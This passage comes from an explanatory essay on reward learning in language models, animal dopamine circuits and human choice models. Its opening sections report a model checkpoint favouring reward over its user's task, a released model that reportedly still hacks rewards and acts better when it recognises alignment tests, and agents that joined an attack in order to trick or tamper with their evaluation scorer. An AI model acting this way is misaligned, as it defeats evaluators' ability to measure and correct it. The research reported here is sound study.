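In these cases the late checkpoint chose a reward over the task its user had set, which is part of the behaviour Turner predicted ordinary RL would not reliably produce. However, the prompts were narrow and artificial, and the model did not try to tamper with the reward signal. The results count against the idea that trained models never aim at a score, but they don't refute Turner's narrower prediction.

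The released o3 had been through safety training, which probably explains its lower rate. It is unclear whether that training removed the reward-seeking or only hid it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers argued that some reward-seeking remained, since the released model still hacks rewards and behaves better when it recognises an alignment test. The late checkpoint's 87% is therefore not a good estimate for the released model. Reward-seeking may also depend on context, because a model that thinks about graders while coding might ignore them in ordinary conversation.

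### Reward as an end or as a means

A model might pursue a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from changing its goals. Højmark and colleagues don't separate these motives, because models with either one do what they think the grader rewards.

One commenter on the number tests thought the late checkpoint's behaviour pointed to the first kind, because a schemer would avoid such an obvious trick, which would alert developers who could train it away. The researcher replied that a schemer might judge, perhaps correctly, that nobody would retrain it thoroughly over a toy example. The researcher doubted that this model was pursuing a long-term goal, since it wasn't capable of long tasks, but still concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

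The same ambiguity arises outside artificial tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that the reason the agents gave most often for joining was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

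### Reward-seeking in a former predictor

The o3 results show that reward-seeking can grow in a system that began as a text predictor. But it grew while OpenAI was training the system with RL, whereas Leventov's conjecture is about systems that aren't trained this way. Every model Højmark and colleagues tested had also been through some RL, so their results can't show how much reward-seeking would come from prediction alone.

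The tests also found no inner reinforcement learner. The models acquired their new beliefs about the grader by learning to predict documents, and then acted on those beliefs, like the visitor who pulled the left lever because of a notice. An active inference agent whose preferences included a high score could pass the same test without learning anything from reward.

A closer test of the conjecture would use the paired documents on a model trained only on text, before any RL. But even a large gap would be ambiguous, because the model might be imitating reward-chasing AI systems from its training text, as Llama may have done.

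## What recordings from brains show about reward learning

A language model may act like a reinforcement learner because its training text describes reinforcement learners. Animals have no such text to imitate, so signs of reinforcement learning in their brains need a different explanation. Neuroscientists have looked for these signs mainly in midbrain neurons that release *dopamine*, a chemical messenger. These neurons send dopamine to the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions, and to the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

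### Dopamine as a TD error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in the pattern of a TD error. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. If the juice comes without warning, the monkey expected nothing, so the error is 1. If a light then comes on shortly before each drop, the light eventually gains a value of 1. Nothing predicts the light, so the error now occurs when it comes on.

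| Situation | TD error at the light | TD error when juice is due | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | No light | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst at the juice |
| Light, then juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Burst at the light, little change at the juice |
| Light, then no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Burst at the light, pause when juice is due |

The omitted juice is the most informative case. Nothing happens at that moment except that the expected juice doesn't arrive, so a neuron that simply responded to juice would not pause.

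The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the classic account, in which dopamine errors update the value of the preceding cue. Recordings alone can't show that dopamine has this effect, so *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* also cites experiments in *optogenetics*, in which researchers make neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off. If dopamine carries an error that changes later behaviour, brains fit both the algorithm reading and the value reading, but whether they fit the goal reading is a separate question.

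### A second learner in the prefrontal cortex

Recordings suggest that the prefrontal cortex has an RL algorithm of its own. These recordings are the starting point for the theory that Wang and colleagues used their slot machine network to support. In one experiment they cite, monkeys chose between two targets whose chances of giving juice changed from time to time. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried information about the monkey's last choice, whether it had earned juice, the current values of the targets and the monkey's next choice.

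Other recordings suggested that dopamine neurons reflect information that a model-free learner would not store. In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, only one of two targets gave juice at any time, and the targets occasionally swapped roles. After a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other target, even though the monkey had not yet tried that one since the swap. A learner that keeps a separate value for each target would have to try both to update both values.

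Wang and colleagues explain these findings with the hypothesis that the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the striatum and thalamus form a recurrent network, which receives information about recent actions and rewards. In their account, dopamine prediction errors slowly adjust the network's connections while the animal meets many related tasks. The network becomes a second reinforcement learner, which learns each new task through changes in its activity. It also sends its value estimates to the dopamine neurons, so the neurons' prediction errors reflect what the animal has inferred as well as what it has experienced.

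The hypothesis suggests a new interpretation of some older experiments. When Stopper and colleagues blocked dopamine just as a lever delivered food, rats chose that lever less often, and when they triggered dopamine as the lever failed to deliver, rats chose it more often. Neuroscientists usually take this to mean that dopamine changed the strength of connections between neurons. But dopamine might also carry information about the reward into the prefrontal network, whose activity could then change the next choice without changing the connections.

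Wang and colleagues made two predictions about dopamine. If dopamine trains the prefrontal learner, disrupting brief dopamine signals during early training should prevent model-based behaviour from developing. If the prefrontal network supplies the value estimates, disabling it should remove the signs of inference from dopamine signals. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the second prediction. Dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum, reflected values that the animals could only have inferred, and this depended partly on activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

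If the hypothesis is right, brains contain an inner reinforcement learner that is trained by another reinforcement learner. In Leventov's conjecture, the trainer is an active inference agent instead.

### Blocking new connections in mice

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested whether mice learn in these two ways. Each mouse licked left or right for water. One side was more likely to give water, and the chances changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice became better at following the rewards.

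The team gave some mice a light-activated protein that stops neurons from strengthening their connections but leaves existing connections and normal firing intact. In five of these mice, they activated it in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, throughout 30 training sessions. These mice learned to use past rewards more slowly than five control mice. The same treatment made no detectable difference in another five mice that had already mastered the task.

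When the team silenced the area's activity in about 13% of trials, expert mice largely stopped using past rewards to make the next choice, then largely recovered on the following trials. So the mice needed new connections there to become good learners, but once they were good, they needed only the area's activity. Value signals in the area grew stronger during training and tracked the mice's use of past rewards.

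This is what Wang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts for the prefrontal cortex, and it is the best evidence so far that an animal's brain contains an inner learner. However, the protein doesn't block every kind of change in connections, and connections elsewhere in the brain might store the values of the two sides. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) had concluded, as in their paper's title, that *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. The mice made less use of past rewards even when the team silenced the area only just before a choice. But in a learner that works through activity, silencing the area at that moment could disrupt the memory of past rewards as well as the choice.

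Hattori and colleagues also did not manipulate dopamine, so their results don't show what trains the orbitofrontal cortex. Dopamine errors might train it, but so might a process that improves the animal's predictions of what it will observe, which would be much closer to Leventov's conjecture. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* has the same limitation. Its mice kept improving across a series of problems with the same structure, as learners that learn to learn would, but several training processes could produce this improvement.

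### Learning by looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) challenges the classic account of dopamine. In TD learning, an animal starts from a cue and predicts what will follow. The paper proposes that animals instead start from a reward and look back for its cause. Its algorithm tests whether a cue precedes rewards more often than expected by chance, then converts the result into a prediction. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn what causes it.

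The two approaches can give different results for the same cue. Suppose a tone sounds 20 times and sugar water follows every time. The chance of a reward given the tone is 1, and so is the chance that a tone came before any given reward. If 20 more rewards then come without a tone, the tone is still always followed by a reward, but only half the rewards follow a tone.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. TD learning predicts that the dopamine response will start strong and weaken slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every animal. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn that sugar was good.

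In another test, mice learned that a tone preceded sugar by 3 seconds. The team then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the tone's value should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice soon adjusted their licking to the new delay, but the dopamine response to the tone didn't change significantly. The team also suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward that followed. Their TD model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but every mouse learned the task.

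These results are strong evidence against the TD models that the team tested, but a TD model's predictions depend on which states it assumes the animal distinguishes. Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every choice of states, which they say makes TD models currently unfalsifiable. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, argued that the team had considered only rather simple versions of TD learning, and that the team's own model can't naturally explain some well-known dopamine responses.

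### New evidence for and against TD errors

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment in which looking back from rewards to what came before them should give the same result in two groups of mice. At first, water followed odour A on 75% of the trials in which the odour appeared. The team then doubled the number of rewards. One group got the extra water without warning, and the other got it after a new odour, C. In both groups, odour A now preceded half of all rewards instead of all of them.

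Mice that got the extra water without warning licked less in response to odour A, but mice that smelled odour C before the extra water kept licking as much as they had previously. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but less in the odour C group. Neither the simplest looking-back measure nor the usual statistical measure of how well a cue predicts a reward can explain the difference.

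TD learning can explain the fall if the mouse assigns a value to the wait between trials. The error at odour A is roughly the odour's value minus the value of the wait. If the odour is worth 0.75 and extra water raises the value of the wait from 0.1 to 0.4, the error falls from 0.65 to 0.35. However, not every TD model explains why odour C matters. If a model assumes that the mouse times everything perfectly, it predicts a fall in both groups, because the next reward is equally close in both. Qian and colleagues found a set of states that fits the results, and recurrent networks they trained with TD errors developed a similar set by themselves. This partly answers the complaint that a modeller can always find states to suit the data.

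In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the looking-back account with an assumption of its own. It suggests that mice may treat two odours that both precede water as the same kind of cue. Every reward would then still follow a cue of that kind when odour C is present, which would protect the response to odour A. This is plausible, but it gives the looking-back account some of the flexibility that its supporters object to in TD learning.

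*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a regularity that ordinary TD models don't predict. Two groups of mice learned that a tone preceded sugar water, with trials 60 seconds apart for one group and 600 seconds apart for the other.

| Gap between trials | Trials before mice licked at the tone | Trials before dopamine responded to the tone |
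|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 94 | 36 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 3.6 |

Both groups needed about an hour and a half of training before they licked at the tone, so nine out of ten trials in the faster schedule seem to have been wasted. A modeller could fit these results by making the TD learning rate ten times higher for the longer gap, but nothing in the standard algorithm accounts for this difference. In the looking-back model, it follows from the way rewards trigger learning.

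Some of the newest evidence for TD comes from the brain's wiring. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports work by Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard, which also ran the experiment with odours A and C. When the team stimulated a certain type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet. If the stimulated neurons carry value, the burst represents the current value and the delayed quiet subtracts the value a moment earlier. This resembles the γV(s′) − V(s) part of the TD error, and the relative strength of the burst and the quiet could set the discount factor, γ.

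Dopamine neurons responded this way even in untrained mice, so the circuit seems able to compute TD errors before the animal has learned the task. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed the looking-back model, told Mesa that the findings don't totally rule it out, since his model also involves a difference between the present and previous states. Another neuroscientist noted that the team had measured changes in facial expression after training with odours, and said that an effect on choices would be stronger evidence.

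### Dopamine as a learning rate

An animal could learn from rewards without dopamine carrying the error. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue that dopamine controls how much the animal learns from each trial. In their model, a mouse compares how quickly it collected a reward with how quickly it expected to. This comparison sets the direction in which its behaviour changes, and dopamine sets the size of the change. The mouse improves its policy directly, like the slot machine player that stores only its probability of pulling the left lever.

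The team trained mice with a tone that came 1.5 seconds before sweetened water. If dopamine signalled the reward prediction error, mice with stronger dopamine responses to the water should have learned faster. But the mice with the strongest responses in the first 100 trials were the slowest to collect the water after 700 trials. This was a correlation in nine mice, so the team then ran an intervention.

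Researchers roughly doubled the dopamine response to water in eleven mice, but only on certain trials. Five mice got the extra dopamine when they had licked in anticipation of the water, and the other six got it when they hadn't. The five ended up licking less in anticipation than the six, and their dopamine response to the tone was much smaller (0.3 compared with 2.6 standard deviations). If dopamine reinforced whatever the animal had just done, the five should have come to lick more in anticipation. The learning-rate model had correctly predicted that they would lick less. A mouse that licks early is already doing well, so it is more likely to fall short of its expected speed than to exceed it, and extra dopamine makes it learn more from the times it falls short.

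Stronger stimulation reversed the effect. When the team stimulated for 500 milliseconds at high power, instead of 150 at low power, extra dopamine after early licking increased licking. Optogenetic studies that use strong stimulation may therefore produce the effects of an error signal even if natural dopamine works differently. This weakens one of the main causal arguments for the classic account, but Coddington and colleagues still describe a reinforcement learner, in which dopamine is neither a value nor a TD error.

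### Learning to repeat an action

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that seems independent of reward. Their mice heard a cloud of high or low tones and went to a port on the left or right. In the nucleus accumbens region, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, further back, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to rewards.

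The team interprets this second signal as an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it. If a mouse expects to go left after low tones with a strength of 0.6 and does go left, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength then rises to 0.64, whether or not the mouse gets water. This is a *habit process*, which strengthens an action each time the animal takes it, whatever the outcome.

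As predicted, the signal shrank as the mice learned which way they would go after each sound. It grew again when the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise and the mice made the same movement. It didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine in the tail during a choice made mice more likely to repeat that choice in later trials. Mice that lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail learned the task more slowly and less well.

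A habit process can't discover which port gives a reward. In the team's model, a learner driven only by action prediction errors kept choosing at random, but a reward learner combined with a habit process did better than the reward learner alone. The reward learner finds the right action, and repetition then stores it as a habit. An experienced animal can therefore keep choosing an action that was once rewarded, even though the part of the brain now controlling the choice doesn't represent reward.

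### Dopamine as confidence in a plan

Active inference offers an explanation of dopamine that does not involve reward prediction errors. Friston and his collaborators propose that dopamine signals c, an agent's confidence in its ranking of plans. The agent weights each plan by exp(−cG), where G is the plan's expected free energy. If the agent is choosing between two levers and G is lower by 1 for pulling the left one, it pulls left 73% of the time when c is 1 and 95% of the time when c is 3.

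Changes in the agent's confidence can produce the classic dopamine pattern. A light that announces juice makes the agent more confident that its plan will lead to the outcome it prefers. Its confidence doesn't rise further when the juice arrives on time, and it falls if the juice doesn't come. In simulations that Thomas FitzGerald, Raymond Dolan and Friston published in 2015, the signal closely resembled recordings from animals learning which actions brought rewards. Simulated loss of dopamine made the agent perform worse but didn't stop it learning.

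If dopamine signals confidence, changing it should affect the present choice, whereas if it signals an error, changing it should affect later ones. When Coddington and colleagues boosted the dopamine response to a tone, their mice licked 2.3 times a second on that trial, the same as without the boost. The extra dopamine in Greenstreet and colleagues' mice changed later choices but not the choice during which it arrived. Both results favour a teaching signal, but they aren't decisive. A trained mouse may already be so confident that more confidence makes no visible difference, and stimulation during a choice may come too late to alter it.

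### Reward learning as the basic design or as a part

Researchers can record from a brain to find out whether it contains a signal like a TD error, and intervene on that signal to find out whether the animal needs it to learn. It is harder to tell whether RL is the brain's basic design or one part of an inference system, because both designs could contain the same signal. For example, Milosevic and colleagues wrote an algorithm to minimise expected free energy, and it computes an error in the form of a TD error.

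The best current TD models also include inference. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes*, a 2025 commentary on the experiment with odours A and C, interprets the dopamine signals as errors computed from the animal's beliefs about its state. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) similarly report that *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*. In such a system, inference identifies the animal's situation, and TD learning assigns a value to that situation. The dopamine signal doesn't show whether one process trained the other or they developed side by side.

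Dopamine also responds to errors unrelated to reward. Costa and colleagues found that dopamine in rats followed errors in predicting both neutral cues and reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons led rats to connect cues with later events, without giving the cues any value of their own. These findings resemble the TD errors Llama computed for words that brought it no points. If most dopamine errors are like this, reward may be just one of many things the system predicts, which would favour inference as the basic design.

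Wang and colleagues proposed disrupting brief dopamine signals during early training, which could provide evidence in either direction. If animals without those signals never learned to infer the structure of a task, that would suggest reward learning builds the ability to infer. If they still learned the structure and failed only to adjust their choices to rewards, that would suggest reward learning is part of a system that works mainly by inference. More direct support for Leventov would require finding a prefrontal reinforcement learner that develops without dopamine errors but fails to develop when the animal's learning from its sensory predictions is disrupted.

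The dopamine circuit in untrained mice already produces TD-like responses, so this ability probably comes from evolution and early development rather than from the rewards the mice received in the experiment. If reinforcement learners do emerge during an animal's life, they are therefore more likely to arise in the prefrontal cortex than in the dopamine circuit.

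## What human choice experiments show about reward learning

Brain recordings can show that an animal computes something like a TD error, but not how much its choices depend on that error. To study this dependence in people, psychologists write competing accounts of learning as computer models and test which one best predicts people's choices.

### How researchers compare models

A model of someone playing a slot machine gives a probability to each possible pull, based on the pulls and payouts so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the pulls the person made gives the model's *likelihood*, L. The researcher sets the model's free parameters, such as its learning rate, to the values that maximise L for that person.

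Extra parameters almost always raise L, even if they capture only noise, so researchers penalise them. Two common scores, for a model with k parameters and a record of n choices, are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. Suppose a model with 5 parameters gives someone's 200 choices a geometric mean probability of 0.60, and a model with 7 parameters gives them 0.61. The larger model has the better AIC (211.7 against 214.3), but the smaller one has the better BIC (230.8 against 234.8). With enough data, researchers can avoid choosing a penalty for extra parameters by fitting the models to some people and testing them on others.

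The best-fitting model may still be wrong, since it has only been compared with the models researchers thought to include. Researchers therefore also use the fitted models to simulate choices in the same task and check whether the results resemble people's behaviour. Nearly every model tends to repeat a choice that was rewarded, so this pattern does little to distinguish between them. The useful patterns are those that the models predict differently.

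### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task. Wang and colleagues later gave a version of it to their network. Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols, each of which led to its usual "room" (a coloured screen) 70% of the time. Each room offered two more symbols, whose chances of paying money drifted slowly.

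As with the network, the two strategies respond differently to a win in the unusual room. If the win raises the value of that room's best option by 0.1, a planner raises the value of the symbol it chose first by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the value of the other symbol by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The planner therefore tends to switch to the other symbol, whereas a model-free learner would repeat its first choice.

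People seemed to use both strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if they had reached the unusual room. The effect of winning was positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the planner's pattern appeared in 10. A model that mixed the two kinds of value fitted better overall than either strategy alone, with median weights of 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. Many later studies found a similar mixture. For example, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports an average of 0.63 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the pure strategies.

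*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that under some conditions a model-free strategy can look model-based on this task, so people's choices are not decisive evidence of planning. The original task also gave people little incentive to plan, since planning did not improve performance in the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*

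The opposite mistake is also possible. Hare and Feher da Silva report in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that people in one of their earlier experiments responded to rewards in a way that neither strategy could explain, apparently because they had misunderstood the task. For *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they replaced the abstract instructions with a story in which physical causes led from each choice to its result. People given the story behaved, on average, much more like pure planners.

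A planner with a wrong model of the task can easily look model-free. Suppose a player believes the first symbol also affects the chance of winning in whichever room comes next. After a win in the unusual room, this player gives the first symbol some of the credit and becomes more likely to choose it again.

Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment with the better instructions. People again planned more, but a win still made them more likely to repeat their first choice. This effect was stronger when each symbol always appeared in the same place, so that people could link it to one key press. So better instructions don't remove all the behaviour that looks model-free, but what remains may have more to do with links between symbols and movements than with stored values.

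### Repeating the same mistake

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) tested that possibility on seven datasets from 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people learned by trial and error which of three keys was right for each of several pictures. Each block had two to six pictures, and each picture appeared at least ten times, mixed in with the others. Feedback was always truthful, and the right key for a picture never changed within a block.

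With two pictures, people were close to perfect. With six, they improved gradually, as a reinforcement learner would. Collins and her collaborators had previously explained this with two processes. *Working memory*, which keeps recent information in mind, can store a result after a single trial, but it forgets quickly and has room for only a few pictures. A model-free reinforcement learner is slower but has no such limit. In most of the fitted models, working memory's share in each choice is

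ρ × min(1, K/n)

where n is the number of pictures, K is how many the person can hold in mind, and ρ is the share when all of them fit. For someone with ρ = 0.9 and K = 3, working memory has a 90% share with two or three pictures and a 45% share with six.

Mistakes show whether the slow process is a reinforcement learner. Every picture has two wrong keys. If a person presses one of them and learns from the bad result, their next mistake on that picture should be more likely to be the other key. Collins therefore counted, for each error, how often the person had already made that same error on that picture and how often they had made the other one. A game with only two options can't provide this measure, because avoiding the wrong option is the same as choosing the right one.

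The theories predict very different choices after a person presses a wrong key. Suppose all three keys start with a value of 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.1. A reinforcement learner lowers the pressed key's value to 0.3. A habit process, which strengthens whatever the person does, raises it to 0.4. With the setting that Collins used for how strongly values influence choices, the reinforcement learner is less than half as likely to press that key again as to press the other wrong key, while the habit process is more than five times as likely.

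People mostly avoided their earlier errors when there were few pictures, but this tendency shrank as the number of pictures grew. With six pictures, it had effectively disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets it reversed late in learning in the larger blocks, so people were more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make the other possible mistake. Random key presses can't explain this, because enough of them to hide the effect would have made people much less accurate than they were.

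Every model with working memory and a reinforcement learner predicted that people would keep avoiding old errors, even with six pictures. Turning off the reinforcement learner's learning from errors didn't fix this, because working memory still influences some choices and makes recent mistakes less likely to be repeated. The slow process apparently has to counteract this by favouring past errors. Collins let the value of an error in the models vary from 0, the usual assumption, to 1, the value of a correct answer. In the best model it was 1, so the slow process strengthened the link between a picture and a key after wrong answers as well as right ones.

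This model fitted best on average in all six datasets and reproduced the errors. The older account still failed when its reinforcement learner could forget, or when it included a preference for certain keys or a tendency to use the same key for many pictures. All the main models already allowed for people pressing the same key twice in a row, so the habit has to be specific to each picture.

Results can still affect the habit in the winning model, though. An error strengthens the link, as a correct answer does, but the model allows the increase to be smaller. If the learning rate were 0.1 after correct answers and 0.05 after errors, a link that started at 1/3 would rise to 0.4 after a correct answer and to about 0.37 after an error. This difference could allow some learning from reward.

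### How a habit can imitate value learning

Collins simulated a slot machine with two levers, whose chances of paying added up to 1, to see what such a habit might be useful for. The simulated player combined a habit with a memory of only the last result from each lever. Each pull moved the habit's strength for that lever a tenth of the way towards 1, whether or not the lever paid.

Without the memory, the habit performed at chance, no matter how likely the better lever was to give a reward. When the memory and the habit contributed equally to choices, the habit came to favour the better lever. This preference was stronger when that lever was more likely to give a reward, much as it would be in a reinforcement learner.

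Suppose both habit strengths start at 0.5 and memory leads the player to pull the better lever eight times out of ten. The strengths are then 0.785 and 0.595. At a middling level of randomness, the habit alone would now pull the better lever 72% of the time, although it has never used a payout. (The strengths can only rise, so in a very long game both would approach 1 and the preference would fade.)

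Greenstreet and colleagues proposed a similar pair of systems for mice, but with a reward learner in place of working memory. In most two-lever experiments, the choices of such a pair would be hard to distinguish from those of a single reinforcement learner. A good fit by an RL model is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that people "behave like reinforcement learners".

The picture task may have discouraged ordinary reinforcement learning, because a single truthful result shows whether a key is right. Collins therefore reanalysed a version with unreliable feedback, in which 34 people had seen sets of three or six pictures. The right key earned positive feedback 92% of the time in some blocks and 77% in others. The model combining working memory and habit again fit people's choices best.

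She defines RL as a process that slowly estimates value from reward prediction errors, without the narrow limits of working memory. But rewards also change the working memory process, which then changes later choices. In the version with unreliable feedback, it can even combine several results using an error-correcting rule. It therefore satisfies the algorithm reading. The finding is evidence against a slow, model-free value learner, but not against learning from reward in general.

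Collins also doesn't rule out that people have such a value learner. A model with working memory, habit and RL reproduced the errors too, though it scored worse than the model without RL. Some earlier experiments tested people after a delay, when working memory could no longer help, and their choices fitted standard RL accounts.

### Models found by neural networks and program search

Researchers can let a computer search for the learning rule instead of writing each model by hand. For *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people. In each round, a player chose one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points. Each option's average payout drifted from round to round.

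The team started with the best of 48 hand-written RL models and replaced parts of it with small neural networks, which could learn any rule that fitted the data. They then predicted the choices of people whose data they hadn't used for fitting, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written RL model | Latest reward and the chosen option's old value, in a fixed formula | 60.6% |
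| Network with the same structure | The same information, in any formula | 60.8% |
| Network with context | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Network with memory | A separate, flexible record of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the history | 68.3% |

Letting the network learn its own update rule made almost no difference, and the rule it learned was close to the usual RL one. The improvement came from letting the model remember more. In the best interpretable model, the part that handles rewards never receives an option's old value, so it turns the latest reward directly into a new value without calculating a prediction error. A separate memory determines how sharply it distinguishes large rewards from small ones.

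People's responses to rising rewards illustrate the difference. Suppose an RL model starts with a value of 50 for an option and has a learning rate of 0.5. After rewards of 40 and then 60, the value is 52.5. After 80 and then 60, it is 62.5, so the model is more likely to stay with the option after its reward has fallen than after it has risen. People were more likely to stay after a rise, as if they expected it to continue. The models with context or memory reproduced this pattern, but the RL models didn't.

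The memory model still includes gradual learning. Its main memory signal rises a little after large rewards and falls a little after small ones, but it tracks how rewarding the game has been lately rather than estimating what each option is worth.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) searched for short computer programs instead. A language model repeatedly edited the programs, an automatic procedure kept those that predicted choices well, and a second stage simplified them. On the same human data, the best-fitting programs predicted choices clearly better than the hand-written RL model and almost as well as the neural networks.

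The programs at first seemed to update the chosen option's value gradually. After simplifying them further, the team found that the latest reward could just replace the old value, as in working memory. The values of the other options drifted towards the recent average reward. This led to a prediction that standard RL models don't make. The last reward from an option should encourage a person to choose it again, but earlier rewards from that option should encourage switching, because they have raised the values of the alternatives and no longer count towards its own. The team went back to the data and found this pattern.

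The two studies share their data and several authors, so they are not independent confirmations. Short memories also work well in this game. A standard calculation from the size of the drift and the noise shows that an ideal player who kept choosing the same option would move their estimate about halfway to each new reward. Replacing the estimate entirely with the latest reward isn't drastically worse. That would be a poor strategy with levers that only win or lose, because a lever that wins 80% of the time would look worthless after every loss. People might average over more rewards in a game like that.

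Results differ in other species. The programs for fruit flies used prediction errors to update their values, with a learning rate that changed over time. The programs for rats in a two-step task usually contained both model-based and model-free values, but Kasenberg and colleagues could typically remove the model-free ones with little or no loss. They regard all the programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict choices well without matching what a brain does.

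### Goals in place of rewards

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a reward, but an inner learner in a person would often have to learn without points or money. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) studied whether people can use an arbitrary goal as a reward. People again learned the right key for each of six pictures. In some blocks the feedback was +1 or +0. In others it was one of two abstract images, and before each trial the screen showed which one was the goal.

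People learned from the images, but less well than from points. Even when a single pair of images was used for the whole block, accuracy was 3 to 10 percentage points lower. It fell further as the number of pairs rose from one to four. People recognised the goal images about as reliably as points, so they hadn't simply lost track of the goal.

In a second experiment, the team used coloured shapes and kept the number of goals the same. In some blocks a simple rule picked out the goals, such as "all filled shapes", while in others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. People learned the keys better in the blocks with a simple rule. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people first hold goals in working memory and then compress them into a rule they can apply automatically, which leaves more working memory for learning.

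A goal held in mind could supply the reward that Leventov's inner learner needs. But the experimenters assigned these goals, so the results don't show how people reward themselves for goals they set themselves. People can also see from a goal image that they pressed the right key. They could remember this and act on it without treating the image as rewarding, much as the players in Guiomar and colleagues' game used red lights as evidence.

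### Active inference against RL

A few teams have fitted active inference models to human choices and compared them with rivals.

| Comparison | People and task | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gijsen and colleagues | 45 people, two-step task with story-like instructions | Mixed model-free and model-based RL | Active inference was the better description of an estimated 82–89% of people |
| Gijsen and colleagues | 233 people, other versions of the two-step task | The same | AIC was level or slightly favoured RL (50–59% of people); BIC favoured active inference (65–68%) |
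| Zhang and colleagues | 25 people, safe or risky path with a clue for sale | Basic model-free and model-based RL | Active inference had the better BIC |
| *The Dopaminergic Midbrain* | 24 people | Maximiser of expected utility | Active inference explained more in 21 people, but only slightly more overall (R² of 0.81 against 0.78) |

The most informative comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning (RL) is *Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022), which used four existing datasets. Active inference did clearly better on the two that Feher da Silva and Hare had collected with their improved instructions, where the RL model underestimated how much people planned. On the other two, which model did better depended on the penalty for extra parameters. The RL model reproduced people's general tendency to repeat a choice after a win in those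 two datasets, but the active inference model did not.

About half of the participants showed some sensitivity to information gain. However, the two models also learned differently. The active inference model kept a probability distribution for each option, with confidence that faded over time, while the RL model kept a single number. Gijsen and colleagues think this contributed to the active inference model's better fit. A reward maximiser with the same beliefs might have fit the data nearly as well.

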